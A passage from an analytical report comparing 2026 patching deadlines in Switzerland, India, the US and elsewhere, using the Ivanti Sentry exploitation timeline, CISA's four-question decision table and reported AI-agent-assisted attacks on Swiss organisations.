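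The test is relevant to what happens after a missed patching deadline. If an attacker gets in through an unpatched gateway on Tuesday evening and nobody is on duty, an AI agent this capable could have taken over much of the network by Wednesday morning. A real company with a night shift might well stop it. The test didn't measure how quickly a model can turn a new patch into an exploit, so it isn't direct evidence of how long the deadline should be.

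VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found signs of exploitation in real attacks for only 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI tools. This rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for new flaws in general. The count can't include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves, and it stops in June, before OpenAI released either Astra model.

In early November the UK NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a new scale. Large software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

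Three weeks later, on the day the Swiss NCSC confirmed its own cases, the British agency announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses were new and that a typical attacker could already get the agents' tools. So far, AI has mostly let attackers work through old weaknesses faster and with less effort. This strongly supports patching flaws that have been public for months, but the argument for patching within a day rests more on what the models can do in tests.

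### How long organizations take

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with flaws in CISA's KEV catalog in 2025. The organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to the report as quoted by CyberScoop.

Part of the reason is that organizations had more to patch. The median number of listed flaws an organization had to deal with also rose, from 11. Verizon's researchers described the problem as "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time."

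At least part of the data comes from scanning software, although news reports describe the organizations as having answered a survey. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) says that the security company Qualys analyzed more than a billion anonymized repair records for Verizon, covering four editions of the report. Scanner records are better evidence than managers' memories of their own patching. But companies that pay for a scanner probably patch faster than those that don't, so the average company may well be slower.

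The 26% fix rate and the 43-day median can't cover the same set of flaws. If organizations fully fixed only about a quarter, more than half have no repair time, so the whole set has no median. The 43 days must cover either only the flaws that organizations fixed or each detection on each machine. Either way, the median doesn't mean that a typical company is free of a flaw after six weeks.

A full fix is also a demanding standard, since a company that patched its VPN gateway within an hour but left the same flaw on one forgotten test machine would not meet it. The figures cover KEV flaws in general, including those on laptops and internal servers. Companies may well be faster on the few internet-facing systems the Swiss recommendation covers, but Verizon's headline figures don't show whether they are.

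The newest AI models can't have caused the slowdown. Verizon's breach data end on 31 October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted research into flaws. Exploited flaws had already become the most common way for attackers to get in for the first time in the report's history, accounting for 31% of breaches.

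VulnCheck found that attackers were using 39% of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication. A company that patches at the median pace of 43 days would fix all of those after attacks had begun. It would also miss a 14-day deadline, an older standard that most organizations don't yet meet even for the flaws they have most reason to fix.

### The Ivanti Sentry flaw, hour by hour

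In June 2026 attackers needed less than a day to exploit CVE-2026-10520, a flaw in Ivanti Sentry. Sentry is a gateway between employees' phones and a company's internal systems, such as its mail servers, and it is usually reachable from the internet. The flaw let an attacker take complete control of the gateway without logging in, according to Help Net Security's *Critical Ivanti Sentry flaw allows root-level remote code execution (CVE-2026-10520)* (2026). It had the maximum CVSS score of 10. Ivanti had found the flaw with the help of a language model and knew of no attacks when it released the patch.

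SecurityWeek's *Ivanti Sentry Exploitation Attempts Hitting Honeypots* dates this to 10 June, but the official CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-10520* (2026), appeared on 9 June at 14:10 UTC, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ivanti security advisory (AV26-567)* (2026) also dates Ivanti's notice to 9 June. That day was the second Tuesday of the month, when administrators also had Microsoft's monthly patches to install. The CVE record doesn't give the hour of the patch, so the times below are counted from the record's appearance at 14:10.

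| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 14:10 | CVE record appears, on the same day as the patch | 0 |
| 10 June, 00:54 | Analysis by the security firm watchTowr, with an exploit, is public by this time | 10 h 44 min |
| 10 June, 09:50 | The tracking service KEVIntel lists the flaw as exploited | 19 h 40 min |
| 10 June | Shadowserver reports many attempted attacks and two systems with backdoors | About a day |
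| 11 June, 19:17 | CISA marks exploitation as "active" and lists the flaw in the KEV catalog the same day | 53 h 7 min |
| 14 June | Deadline for US federal agencies | 5 days |

The time of the public exploit comes from a Reddit post by dx7r__ (2026) linking to watchTowr's article, *More Evidence That Words Don't Mean What We Thought They Meant*, which may have appeared somewhat earlier. The KEVIntel and Shadowserver entries are in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), which rates the evidence behind each at 70% confidence. KEVIntel relied on a public report of a successful attack. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, recorded attempted attacks on its honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers).

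The next table compares four deadlines for an organization that uses all the time it has.

| Deadline | Ends (UTC) | Time exposed to the public exploit | Time exposed after KEVIntel's listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours from release | 10 June, 14:10 | 13 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 days from release | 12 June, 14:10 | 2 days 13 hours | 2 days 4 hours |
| 3 days from KEV listing | 14 June | Up to 4 days 23 hours | Up to 4 days 14 hours |
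| 14 days from release | 23 June, 14:10 | 13 days 13 hours | 13 days 4 hours |

Meeting the 24-hour deadline did not guarantee safety. In Swiss time, the CVE record came out at 16:10 on Tuesday, the exploit was public by 02:54 on Wednesday, and KEVIntel listed the flaw at 11:50 that morning. An administrator who patched before going home on Tuesday finished before the exploit was public. One who started at 08:00 on Wednesday had less than four hours before the listing, and one who waited until the afternoon could have met the deadline and still suffered a break-in.

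An organization with three days to patch would have depended on luck. Shadowserver found 19 vulnerable systems in its 10 June scans and thought attackers had probably compromised all of them. It warned in a post, which Cyber Daily's *Alert! Experts concerned over perfect 10 Ivanti Sentry vulnerability* (2026) reproduces, that "if you have not patched now you are most likely compromised". A 14-day deadline would have protected only systems that attackers couldn't reach or happened to miss.

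The federal deadline followed CISA's new rules of June 2026, which allow three days for the most dangerous flaws. SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability* reports that this flaw qualified because attackers were exploiting it on exposed systems and it could give them total control. CISA listed the flaw quickly, but the three days ran from the listing, so agencies had until five days after the patch was released.

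Ivanti disputes that any customer was harmed. It told Cyber Daily that the reported attacks had hit only honeypots, and that an attacker needs access to a management port that should never be open to the internet. It added that a certificate check blocks outsiders from Sentry systems run through Ivanti's own phone-management product, and that a Sentry that isn't connected to any management product can't be in normal use. In its entry, CISA also describes the danger as limited to unmanaged systems that outsiders can reach.

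Ivanti has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible. Honeypots are designed to look like vulnerable systems, so some of Shadowserver's 19 could have been decoys. The number of real victims may therefore be anywhere from none to a few dozen. The timing is much less in doubt, because decoys record when attackers start trying an exploit, and attackers were trying this one within about a day of the patch. A company that had kept the management port closed was safe under every deadline in the table, including the 14-day one.

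Sentry was also an unusually easy target, because the same attack worked on every exposed system. Attackers had still not exploited Java4Shell on a mass scale almost two weeks after the patch, and a company that patched its Java servers on day ten would probably have been fine. It is hard to tell these two kinds of flaw apart on the day a patch is released, and a general 24-hour deadline spares administrators from having to guess. Unpatched Sentry systems remained at risk for months. On 24 October, Shadowserver's decoys still recorded ten connections from attackers trying the June flaw.

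## The shorter deadlines governments set between May and July 2026

Britain warned on 1 May 2026 that a large number of patches was coming. India and the United States then cut their patching deadlines to days or hours, on 25 May and 10 June respectively, shortly before attackers targeted Ivanti Sentry in June. The Five Eyes agencies and Australia published advice on faster patching in June and July. All five texts cite AI as the reason for patching faster, but India and the United States identify urgent flaws in very different ways.

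### Britain's warning of a patch wave

On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to everything they run. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, he argued that widely used software still contains decades of "technical debt", meaning old or insecure code with many undiscovered flaws. Skilled people with AI tools can now find those flaws far faster, he argued, and each one needs a patch. Computer Weekly reported that he expected a "forced correction" in all types of software, from open source to cloud services.

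He warned more about the number of patches than about the speed of patching. An IT department that copes with ten urgent patches a month may fail at fifty, whatever its deadline. He advised organizations to start with internet-facing systems, switch on automatic updates where they can and plan for more frequent rounds of patching. They may also have to give up some old technology that nobody can secure any more. SQ Magazine also recommends hot patching, which fixes a running program without a restart, and a policy of installing updates by default unless staff have a reason to hold one back.

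The press reports on this did not mention a new deadline in days. The agency's 2024 guidance already recommended patching internet-facing systems within five days. The wave had arrived by November.

### India's deadlines of 12 hours to five days

CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, set specific deadlines in its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). The document is 38 pages long and covers topics ranging from deepfakes to backups, but its deadlines fit in one short table.

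| Flaw | What CERT-In expects |
|---|---|
| Known exploited, on internet-facing and "crown-jewel" systems | Contain at once; patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 12 hours where feasible |
| Critical, reachable from outside | Patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 1 day |
| Known exploited, on internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 1 day, unless other documented controls make up for it |
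| Critical, on high-value internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 3 days |
| High severity | Patch or mitigate within 5 days, according to risk |
| No patch available | Isolate the system, restrict access, filter its traffic, watch it more closely or switch off the faulty feature until a patch exists |

The second row is very close to what the Swiss NCSC recommended six months later. The words "where feasible" appear only in the first row, so the one-day deadline for critical flaws has no such exception. That deadline is easier to meet than it looks, though, because administrators can apply a mitigation or take the system off the internet instead of patching it. Disconnecting a VPN gateway takes minutes, although it cuts off people who are using it to work from home.

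The table doesn't make clear whether the 12-hour deadline applies to systems that are either internet-facing or "crown jewels" (those whose loss would harm the organization most), or only to systems that are both. If a system must be both, an exploited flaw on an ordinary public web server has no deadline of its own unless the flaw is also critical or of high severity. The table also doesn't specify which event starts the deadlines.

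The deadlines have no statutory force. CERT-In calls them "indicative" and encourages organizations to apply the blueprint according to their own risks. In the same document, it reminds them to report cyber incidents within six hours, as its separate directions require. Like Switzerland, India therefore has a fixed deadline for reporting incidents but only non-binding advice on patching.

### The four questions in the American directive

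CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds federal civilian agencies, as did the directives it replaced. CISA explained that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. The directive drops the severity score that set the deadline in 2019 and instead has agencies answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine.

- **Is the machine publicly exposed?** The answer is yes if strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet, wherever it physically stands.
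- **Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?**
- **Can attackers automate the attack?** They must be able to automate four steps reliably: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it.
- **Does the attacker gain total control?** The answer is yes if the exploit gives complete control of the software or reveals everything stored on the system. Limited control counts as "partial", and so does a small random chance of total control.

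CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE number, but the agencies have to answer the first themselves because only they know where they have put their machines.

*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, by CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all 16 combinations of answers. This report adds the count of "yes" answers.

| Row | In KEV catalog | Exposed | Automatable | Total control | "Yes" answers | Time allowed |
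|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No | No | 0 | Next system upgrade |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No | 1 | 14 days |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | 1 | 60 days |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No | 1 | 60 days |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes | 1 | Next system upgrade |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 | 14 days |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 | 14 days |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 14 days |
| 8 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 | 14 days |
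| 9 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 14 days |
| 10 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 60 days |
| 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 3 days |
| 12 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 days and a check for compromise |
| 13 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 days and a check for compromise |
| 14 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 days |
| 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 days and a check for compromise |

Rows 11 to 15 cover the five combinations with three or four "yes" answers, and they are the only rows with a three-day deadline. A flaw can therefore get a "no" on any one of the four questions and still be among the most urgent.

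Row 14 departs furthest from the 2021 directive, which set deadlines only for flaws with evidence of an attack. Under the new table, an agency has three days to patch a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited if the machine is exposed, the attack can be automated and the attacker gains total control. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* states the three-out-of-four rule correctly but leaves out this case when it describes the three-day deadline as one for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

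### Three flaws in the table

On one day in August 2026, CISA added six flaws to the KEV catalog. It gave agencies three days to fix two of them and two weeks to fix the other four, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

One of the three-day flaws, CVE-2026-8452, is in NetScaler, a gateway through which staff log in to company systems from outside. The flaw is in the catalog, and such gateways normally face the internet. An attacker can run code on the gateway without a password, so ComplianceHub.Wiki classes the flaw as automatable and as giving total control. That makes four "yes" answers, which puts the flaw in row 15, with a three-day deadline and a check for compromise.

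One of the two-week flaws, CVE-2015-3246, is in libuser, a Linux component that manages user accounts. It was more than ten years old when CISA listed it. An attacker can use it only after getting onto the machine by some other route, so nobody can automate the whole attack from outside. On an internal server, the flaw therefore counts as in the catalog, not exposed and not automatable. It belongs in row 8 if the attacker gains total control and in row 1 otherwise, and both rows allow 14 days.

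The result can change if libuser runs on a public web server. The first question is about the machine rather than the flaw, so the answer becomes yes even though no outsider can attack libuser directly. Combined with total control, that answer moves the flaw to row 12, which gives the agency three days. Taken literally, the table can give the same flaw two deadlines in the same agency, but the catalog shows only one due date.

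Java4Shell is a harder case because the third question, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, is a matter of judgment. This example assumes a public server, a flaw that CISA hasn't listed, and a successful attack that gives total control. If attackers have to tailor the exploit to each application, the answer is no and the deadline is 14 days (row 9). If somebody publishes an exploit that works on every copy of a popular product, the answer for that product becomes yes and the deadline is three days (row 14).

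### When the answers change

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* points out that the deadlines change with the facts. An agency can change one of those facts by taking a machine off the internet. This extends the deadline from three days to 60 days for a flaw in row 14, which drops to row 10, and from three days to 14 days for flaws in rows 11 and 12. A flaw in row 15 only drops to row 13, so the agency gains no time. This seems sensible, because attackers are already using such a flaw and can automate the attack, and an intruder inside the network doesn't need the machine to be public.

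A new KEV listing can shorten a deadline that is already running. Suppose an agency has 60 days to patch an automatable flaw that gives total control of an internal server, and it schedules the patch for week six. If CISA adds the flaw to the catalog in week two, the flaw moves from row 10 to row 13, and the agency then has three days to patch and must also look for intruders. Agencies therefore need to keep re-sorting flaws after the patch comes out.

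The table gives each deadline's length but not the event that starts it. For Ivanti Sentry, the three days ran from the KEV listing and ended on a Sunday, so weekends count. A flaw in row 14 isn't in the KEV catalog, so its three days have to start from another event.

The law firm Wiley Rein found two other gaps in the guidance (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026). It doesn't cover flaws that attackers are exploiting but CISA hasn't listed yet, or flaws that have no patch. The first gap matters most in row 9. An agency could have 14 days to fix a flaw on a public server while attackers are exploiting it by hand, and the deadline would drop to three days only once CISA had gathered its evidence. The Indian table is more helpful for flaws without a patch, because its last row lists what to do until one is available. CISA treats the patch as the normal remedy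 and asks agencies to contact it if they have severe difficulty installing one.

### Checking for an earlier break-in

For rows 12, 13 and 15, agencies must also carry out what CISA calls forensic triage, a quick examination of the machine for signs of an intruder. In all three rows, attackers are known to use the flaw, it gives them total control, and either the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated. "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor," CISA said in its press release, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. For example, an administrator account that the intruder has created still works after the patch.

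According to Inside Privacy, the timetable in CISA's guidance on carrying out the directive starts when CISA adds a flaw to the catalog.

| Hours after listing | Recommended step |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires the check; call in the response team; set up communications that don't depend on the suspect network |
| 2–24 | Save data that will vanish when the computer is switched off; collect the other evidence, then install the patch |
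| 6–24 | Begin to contain affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorized access, movement to other machines, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
| 48–72 | Report the findings, the actions taken and the next steps |

The order of the steps in the second row matters because some attack tools exist only in the computer's memory, and many patches require a restart, which clears it. An administrator who installs a patch immediately may therefore erase the best evidence of a break-in. Copying the memory first takes time and some skill, and many small organizations have nobody who can do it. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, acknowledged that the check would be new to some federal agencies and offered CISA's help, The Record reported.

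The timetable also has agencies install the patch within 24 hours of the listing. The binding limit is still three days, but for the most dangerous exploited flaws CISA recommends the same speed as Switzerland. However, CISA's 24 hours begin only when it lists the flaw, which in the Ivanti case was more than two days after the patch was released.

CISA requires no check in row 14, presumably because nobody is known to have exploited those flaws. But evidence of attacks often surfaces late, so this is little reassurance to an agency that took the full three days to patch.

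### Why three days, and for how many flaws

Before issuing the directive, CISA tested the four questions on the flaws at one large agency. Only 1% of the flaws needed a patch within three days, and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The rest would have deadlines of 14 or 60 days. Butera said that deferring the low-risk patches should free up time for the urgent ones.

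The 1% comes from a single agency. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* applies it to federal agencies in general, but an agency with many public websites would surely have a larger share. The figure also describes only one point in time, and every new KEV listing can move flaws into the three-day group. Even 1% can be a lot of work if each of those flaws affects hundreds of machines.

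CISA considered a 24-hour deadline. Butera told reporters that the agency chose three days instead because "we do believe that agencies should be able to meet the three-day deadline," AFCEA reported. On this account, CISA based the deadline on what agencies can manage rather than on how fast attackers move. Attackers were trying the Ivanti exploit within about a day of the patch. A binding rule may have to be less strict than a recommendation, because an agency that can't meet the rule is in breach from the start, while a company can miss a recommendation without breaking any rule.

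Agencies had to begin updating their procedures at once and have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, to comply with the full set of deadlines. CISA set short deadlines for exploited flaws before then. The Ivanti deadline came four days after the directive, and in late October agencies had only until Thursday of the same week to fix flaws in PHP, a language used to write many websites. The PHP flaws could let attackers take over government web servers without a password, though it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded, according to *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The December date therefore probably matters most for flaws outside the catalog, including those in row 14.

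The same date applies to companies that sell cloud services to the government. They need a certificate from FedRAMP, the federal program that vets their security. It had planned to make its new rules on vulnerabilities mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the start to 7 December 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certificate only until 7 March 2027, and only if they follow a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will announce to all agencies. FedRAMP also told providers that the monthly scans most of them relied on were no longer enough.

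FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's in one respect and more flexible in another. A provider must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. Under CISA's table, this assumption would move Java4Shell on a public server from row 9 to row 14 and cut the deadline from 14 days to three. But a provider doesn't have to fix a flaw fully by the deadline if it mitigates the flaw enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system over the internet.

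Other contractors must meet the deadlines only if their contracts require it. CISA has told agencies to review their contracts, so the deadlines are likely to apply to many companies.

### The Five Eyes statement and Australia's advice to boards

On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued a joint appeal to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). It warns that AI will transform both attack and defense within months. The second of its five practical actions is to "accelerate patching processes". The first, limiting what outsiders can reach, makes this easier because systems that aren't on the internet need fewer emergency patches.

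The statement sets no deadline in days. Agreeing on one would have been awkward because Australia, Britain and the United States already used different deadlines. The agencies identified operational systems with long update cycles as a particular risk. These include the computers that run machinery, which owners may be able to stop only once or twice a year, so a deadline in days would mean little for them.

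Administrators delay patches partly because they get the blame if a patch takes the website down, while few people notice a break-in that was prevented. A deadline alone can't remove that obstacle. In its guidance of 6 July, the Australian Signals Directorate therefore asks boards to decide, at a meeting, to accept more risk of short outages in internet-facing services from rapid fixes, more frequent maintenance periods, and the occasional patch or mitigation that goes wrong. An administrator who interrupts a service to patch it is then carrying out the board's decision. The Directorate also wants one named executive to be accountable for the risks from attackers' use of AI.

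As a rough example, suppose faster patching causes a web shop 12 extra outages a year of 20 minutes each, or 4 hours in all, and a break-in would close it for two weeks, or 336 hours. Counting lost hours alone, faster patching is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 4 ÷ 336, or about 1.2 percentage points. Counting the harm from stolen customer data as well would lower that threshold. A hospital would get a different answer for a system that doctors need every minute, and the Australian advice covers only brief outages of internet-facing services.

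The guidance also recommends automatic patching of internet-facing services if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or the organization can easily undo it. A web server that runs as a virtual machine is a good candidate, because the administrator can save a copy before the update and restore it within minutes. Automatic patching is a poor fit for a database that converts all its records to a new format during the update. The Australian Signals Directorate advises buying from suppliers that ship security patches separately from new features, since a small patch is less likely to break anything. For organizations that can't keep up, it suggests moving public services to a cloud provider that handles the patching.

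This is in one way the broadest of the 2026 texts, because it calls for rapid patches or mitigations for flaws of all severities in internet-facing services. Attackers can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. It sets no specific deadline for these fixes, but it says organizations should identify all their internet-facing services every day, and remove those they don't need.

### A narrow deadline or a broad one

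CISA set a short deadline for a narrow class of flaws, and CERT-In set one for every critical flaw that outsiders can reach. The two approaches agree on the worst cases but differ on less serious ones. The next table applies both to an internet-facing system. Its first row assumes that CERT-In's 12-hour deadline covers any such system.

| Flaw | BOD 26-04 | CERT-In |
|---|---|---|
| Medium severity, in the KEV catalog, automatable, partial control | 3 days | 12 hours where feasible |
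| Critical, not exploited, automatable, total control | 3 days | 1 day |
| Critical, not exploited, not automatable, total control | 14 days | 1 day |
| High severity, not exploited, not automatable, total control | 14 days | 5 days |
| Medium severity, not exploited, not automatable, partial control | 60 days | None given |

The main disagreement is in the third row, where CERT-In would have somebody work through the night on a flaw that CISA would leave for two weeks. If an attacker has to prepare each attack by hand, most organizations will probably not be hit in the first few days, so CISA's longer deadline adds little risk. That reasoning fails if AI agents do the preparation. An attack that once needed a patient expert for each target could then be automated even though the flaw itself hadn't changed, and CISA would have to revise its deadline quickly enough to keep up.

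CERT-In's approach needs less information than the American table. The severity grade usually comes with the patch, and an organization should know which of its systems are public, so it can start work within minutes. The American table requires someone to look up three answers, and they may have to check them again a week later. But a severity grade is a crude measure. Organizations in India would have five days to patch Java4Shell at its official score of 8.1, but one day under the newer scoring version, which rates it critical.

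The patch wave also adds more work under a broad deadline than under a narrow one. A company that handles five critical patches a month on its public systems, at three hours each, spends 15 hours on them. If AI-assisted research quadruples the number of patches, the company spends 60 hours, many of them at night and on weekends because each patch is due within a day. The number of exploited flaws has so far grown more slowly than the number of disclosed ones, so most of the American three-day class should grow more slowly too. Row 14 is the exception because newly discovered flaws are added to it whether or not anyone exploits them.

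CISA's questions are more useful to large organizations than to small ones. A firm with three public systems would spend longer answering them than installing the patches, so it is better off treating every critical flaw as urgent. A federal department with tens of thousands of machines has to delay most patches and needs a defensible way to choose which ones.

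## The November 2026 attacks and the 24-hour recommendation

The Swiss NCSC published its 24-hour deadline a few days after it first heard of AI agents attacking Swiss organizations. It announced both in the same notice, so the attacks look like the reason for the deadline. But the public record of the attacks is limited to four sets of figures that don't agree and one victim's account of its own break-in.

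### Four counts in two weeks

In its notice of 24 November, the Swiss NCSC reported attacks on companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. It didn't say how many, but it wrote that the attackers had got in every time.

Florian Schütz, the agency's director, gave the first figures to SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster, on 26 November. The agency had confirmed five cases, and the attackers had broken in in four of them (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). They breached two of the three targets that operated critical infrastructure, so they must also have breached both of the others. The victims included small and medium-sized companies that had come forward voluntarily. Schütz said there had been no major outages. It was still unclear who was behind the attacks.

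Netzwoche reported that by 2 December attackers had targeted ten institutions in four sectors and broken into three: a cantonal authority, an IT service provider and an educational institution. They failed to get into five other cantonal authorities and two financial companies.

Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026), dated 7 December, puts the number of reports at twelve, all about critical infrastructure. It lists the same ten targets and adds a successful attack in the postal sector under a bug bounty program, in which an organization invites security researchers to attack it and pays them for the flaws they find. At least one of the twelve reports was therefore not about a crime. The article gives no details of the twelfth.

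| Date | Group counted | Cases | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | All attacks with AI agents known to the agency | Not given | All |
| 26 November | Confirmed cases, including small companies | 5 | 4 |
| 2 December | Institutions in four sectors | 10 | 3 |
| 7 December | Reports about critical infrastructure | 12 | At least 4, including the one by paid researchers |

These counts are inconsistent, because a running total of break-ins can't fall from four to three. They may cover different groups of victims, but the agency has not publicly explained the difference. The table therefore does not establish that the success rate fell from 100% to 30% in eight days.

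Any success rate would be doubtful because it would depend on who reports attacks. The legal reporting duty covers only serious attacks, so an operator that fends off an agent usually does not have to report it, and small companies have no reporting duty. When an agent tries thousands of addresses, the only trace at most of them may be a few log lines that nobody reads.

BACS received the twelve reports within a few weeks, which is still a lot in so short a time. Its half-yearly report, *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026), counts 145 reportable incidents in the second half of 2025, or about 24 a month for attacks of every kind. Some of the twelve reports, however, may not have fallen under the duty to report.

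### The break-in at the University of Lugano

The Swiss NCSC doesn't name victims, but the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano disclosed its own breach on 19 November. Corriere del Ticino's *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026) quotes its statement at length. Between 9 and 17 November, outsiders gained access to data by exploiting a flaw in the software behind the online forms the university used for surveys, scholarship requests and some job applications. The server held people's answers and attached documents, so the intruders could probably read CVs and proof of income as well as names and addresses.

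The university said it had secured the server immediately and had informed the authorities and the people whose data might be affected. It was still investigating the cause and extent of the breach.

The next day Alan Valnegri, the university's director of operations, blamed AI agents. In Corriere del Ticino's *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026), he said they constantly watched the network for weaknesses and had exploited a flaw in one of the university's programs. Staff noticed the attack because it also disrupted the forms system. The university warned 8,000 users. Valnegri said it was the first successful attack on the university, and that investigators would probably trace it only as far as rented servers in a country where the renter can stay anonymous.

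Part of his evidence for an agent comes from the system logs, which, according to Netzwoche, suggested an automated attack because the intruder had opened all the files at the same time. That is good evidence against a person clicking through folders, but a simple script without AI can also copy a whole directory at once. To identify an agent, investigators would look for signs that it changed its approach after a failed attempt, or for traces of a known tool. They may have such evidence. The agency's count of 2 December includes a break-in at an educational institution, probably USI, and the agency may have had its own reasons for classing it as an agent's work.

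Neither the statement nor Valnegri's account names the forms software or mentions a patch, so it isn't publicly known whether a patch for the flaw existed. Valnegri said the university continually updates its monitoring systems, but those are not the forms software. The flaw was probably not Java4Shell, since the intruders first got in eight days before Oracle released the patch for it.

The missing date decides whether a 24-hour deadline would have helped. The table tries out four possibilities.

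| Hypothetical release of the patch | 24-hour deadline ends | 14-day deadline ends | Effect on a break-in on 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 2 October | 15 October | Either deadline prevents it |
| 5 November | 6 November | 19 November | Only the 24-hour deadline prevents it |
| 12 November | 13 November | 26 November | Neither prevents it |
| No patch by 17 November | None | None | Neither prevents it |

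The third case is not clear-cut because the sources date the theft differently. The newspaper gives 9 and 17 November, which could mean the intruders came twice, while the university gives the whole period between those dates. If they did return for more data, a patch on 13 November might have kept them out the second time, unless they had already created another way in.

### What the agents exploited

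The Swiss NCSC gives two examples of the tools, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, both of which anyone can obtain. It found that the number of such agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October, but it published neither figure, so the absolute increase is unknown. The agency presumably counted running copies that respond to internet scans. If so, the count includes copies that security testers use for legitimate work and omits those that careful attackers have hidden. Inside IT reports the increase under a heading about a doubling of attacks, but the increase was in reachable agents.

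According to the agency, the agents get in through default or easily guessed passwords and through known software flaws. Patching fixes the flaws but not the passwords, so an agent can still log in to a fully patched VPN gateway that accepts its default password. The agency hasn't published how many of the break-ins began each way. If most began with passwords, faster patching would have prevented few of them.

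A "known" flaw may have become public last week or in 2019. No public account of these attacks gives the age of the flaw or the date of its patch, so no break-in is known to have used a flaw patched only days earlier. The attacks are therefore a good argument for changing default passwords and patching old flaws. The case for patching within 24 hours has to rest on other evidence, such as the attacks on Ivanti Sentry, where attackers were trying an exploit within about a day of the patch.

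The agency may know more than it has published. According to Inside IT, a spokeswoman said it treats reports as confidential and releases information about an incident only if this helps protect others or the victim agrees. One of the unnamed victims might well have been a few days late with a patch, but the agency could have mentioned such a case without naming anyone, and it would have been a strong argument for its deadline.

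A different Swiss break-in comes closer to supporting that argument. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Swiss government says SharePoint-linked data breach affected hundreds of accounts* reported that the government had confirmed a break-in to SharePoint servers at its own IT office. Investigators suspected that the attackers had used recent SharePoint flaws. The government disconnected the servers and believed they had held no confidential data. Nobody has linked the attack to AI agents, and the flaws being recent doesn't mean a patch was available in time. Still, the attack suggests that new flaws were a danger to Swiss public servers before anyone reported the involvement of AI agents.

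### The patching sentence in English and German

The 24-hour deadline is a single sentence in a list that BACS published in several languages. The English version is stricter than the German one, *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*.

| Point | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| When to start on all six measures | "without delay" | "zeitnah" (promptly) |
| How fast to install critical updates | "as soon as possible" | "schnellstmöglich" (as fast as possible) |
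| Latest time | "no later than 24 hours after release" | "spätestens nach 24 Stunden" (after 24 hours at the latest) |

The German sentence has no equivalent of "after release", so it doesn't specify when the 24 hours start. Most readers would probably assume they start at release, and the English version confirms this. But most Swiss administrators will read the advice in German, French or Italian, and someone who reads only the German could count from when the IT department learns of the update.

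Oracle released its Java4Shell patch at 22:00 Swiss time on Tuesday 17 November. If the recommendation had already applied and the 24 hours had run from the patch's release, they would have ended at 22:00 on Wednesday. An administrator who read about the patch at 08:00 on Wednesday would have had 14 hours left, only about nine of them in a normal working day. If the 24 hours had run from the moment of reading, the administrator would have had until 08:00 on Thursday, ten hours later.

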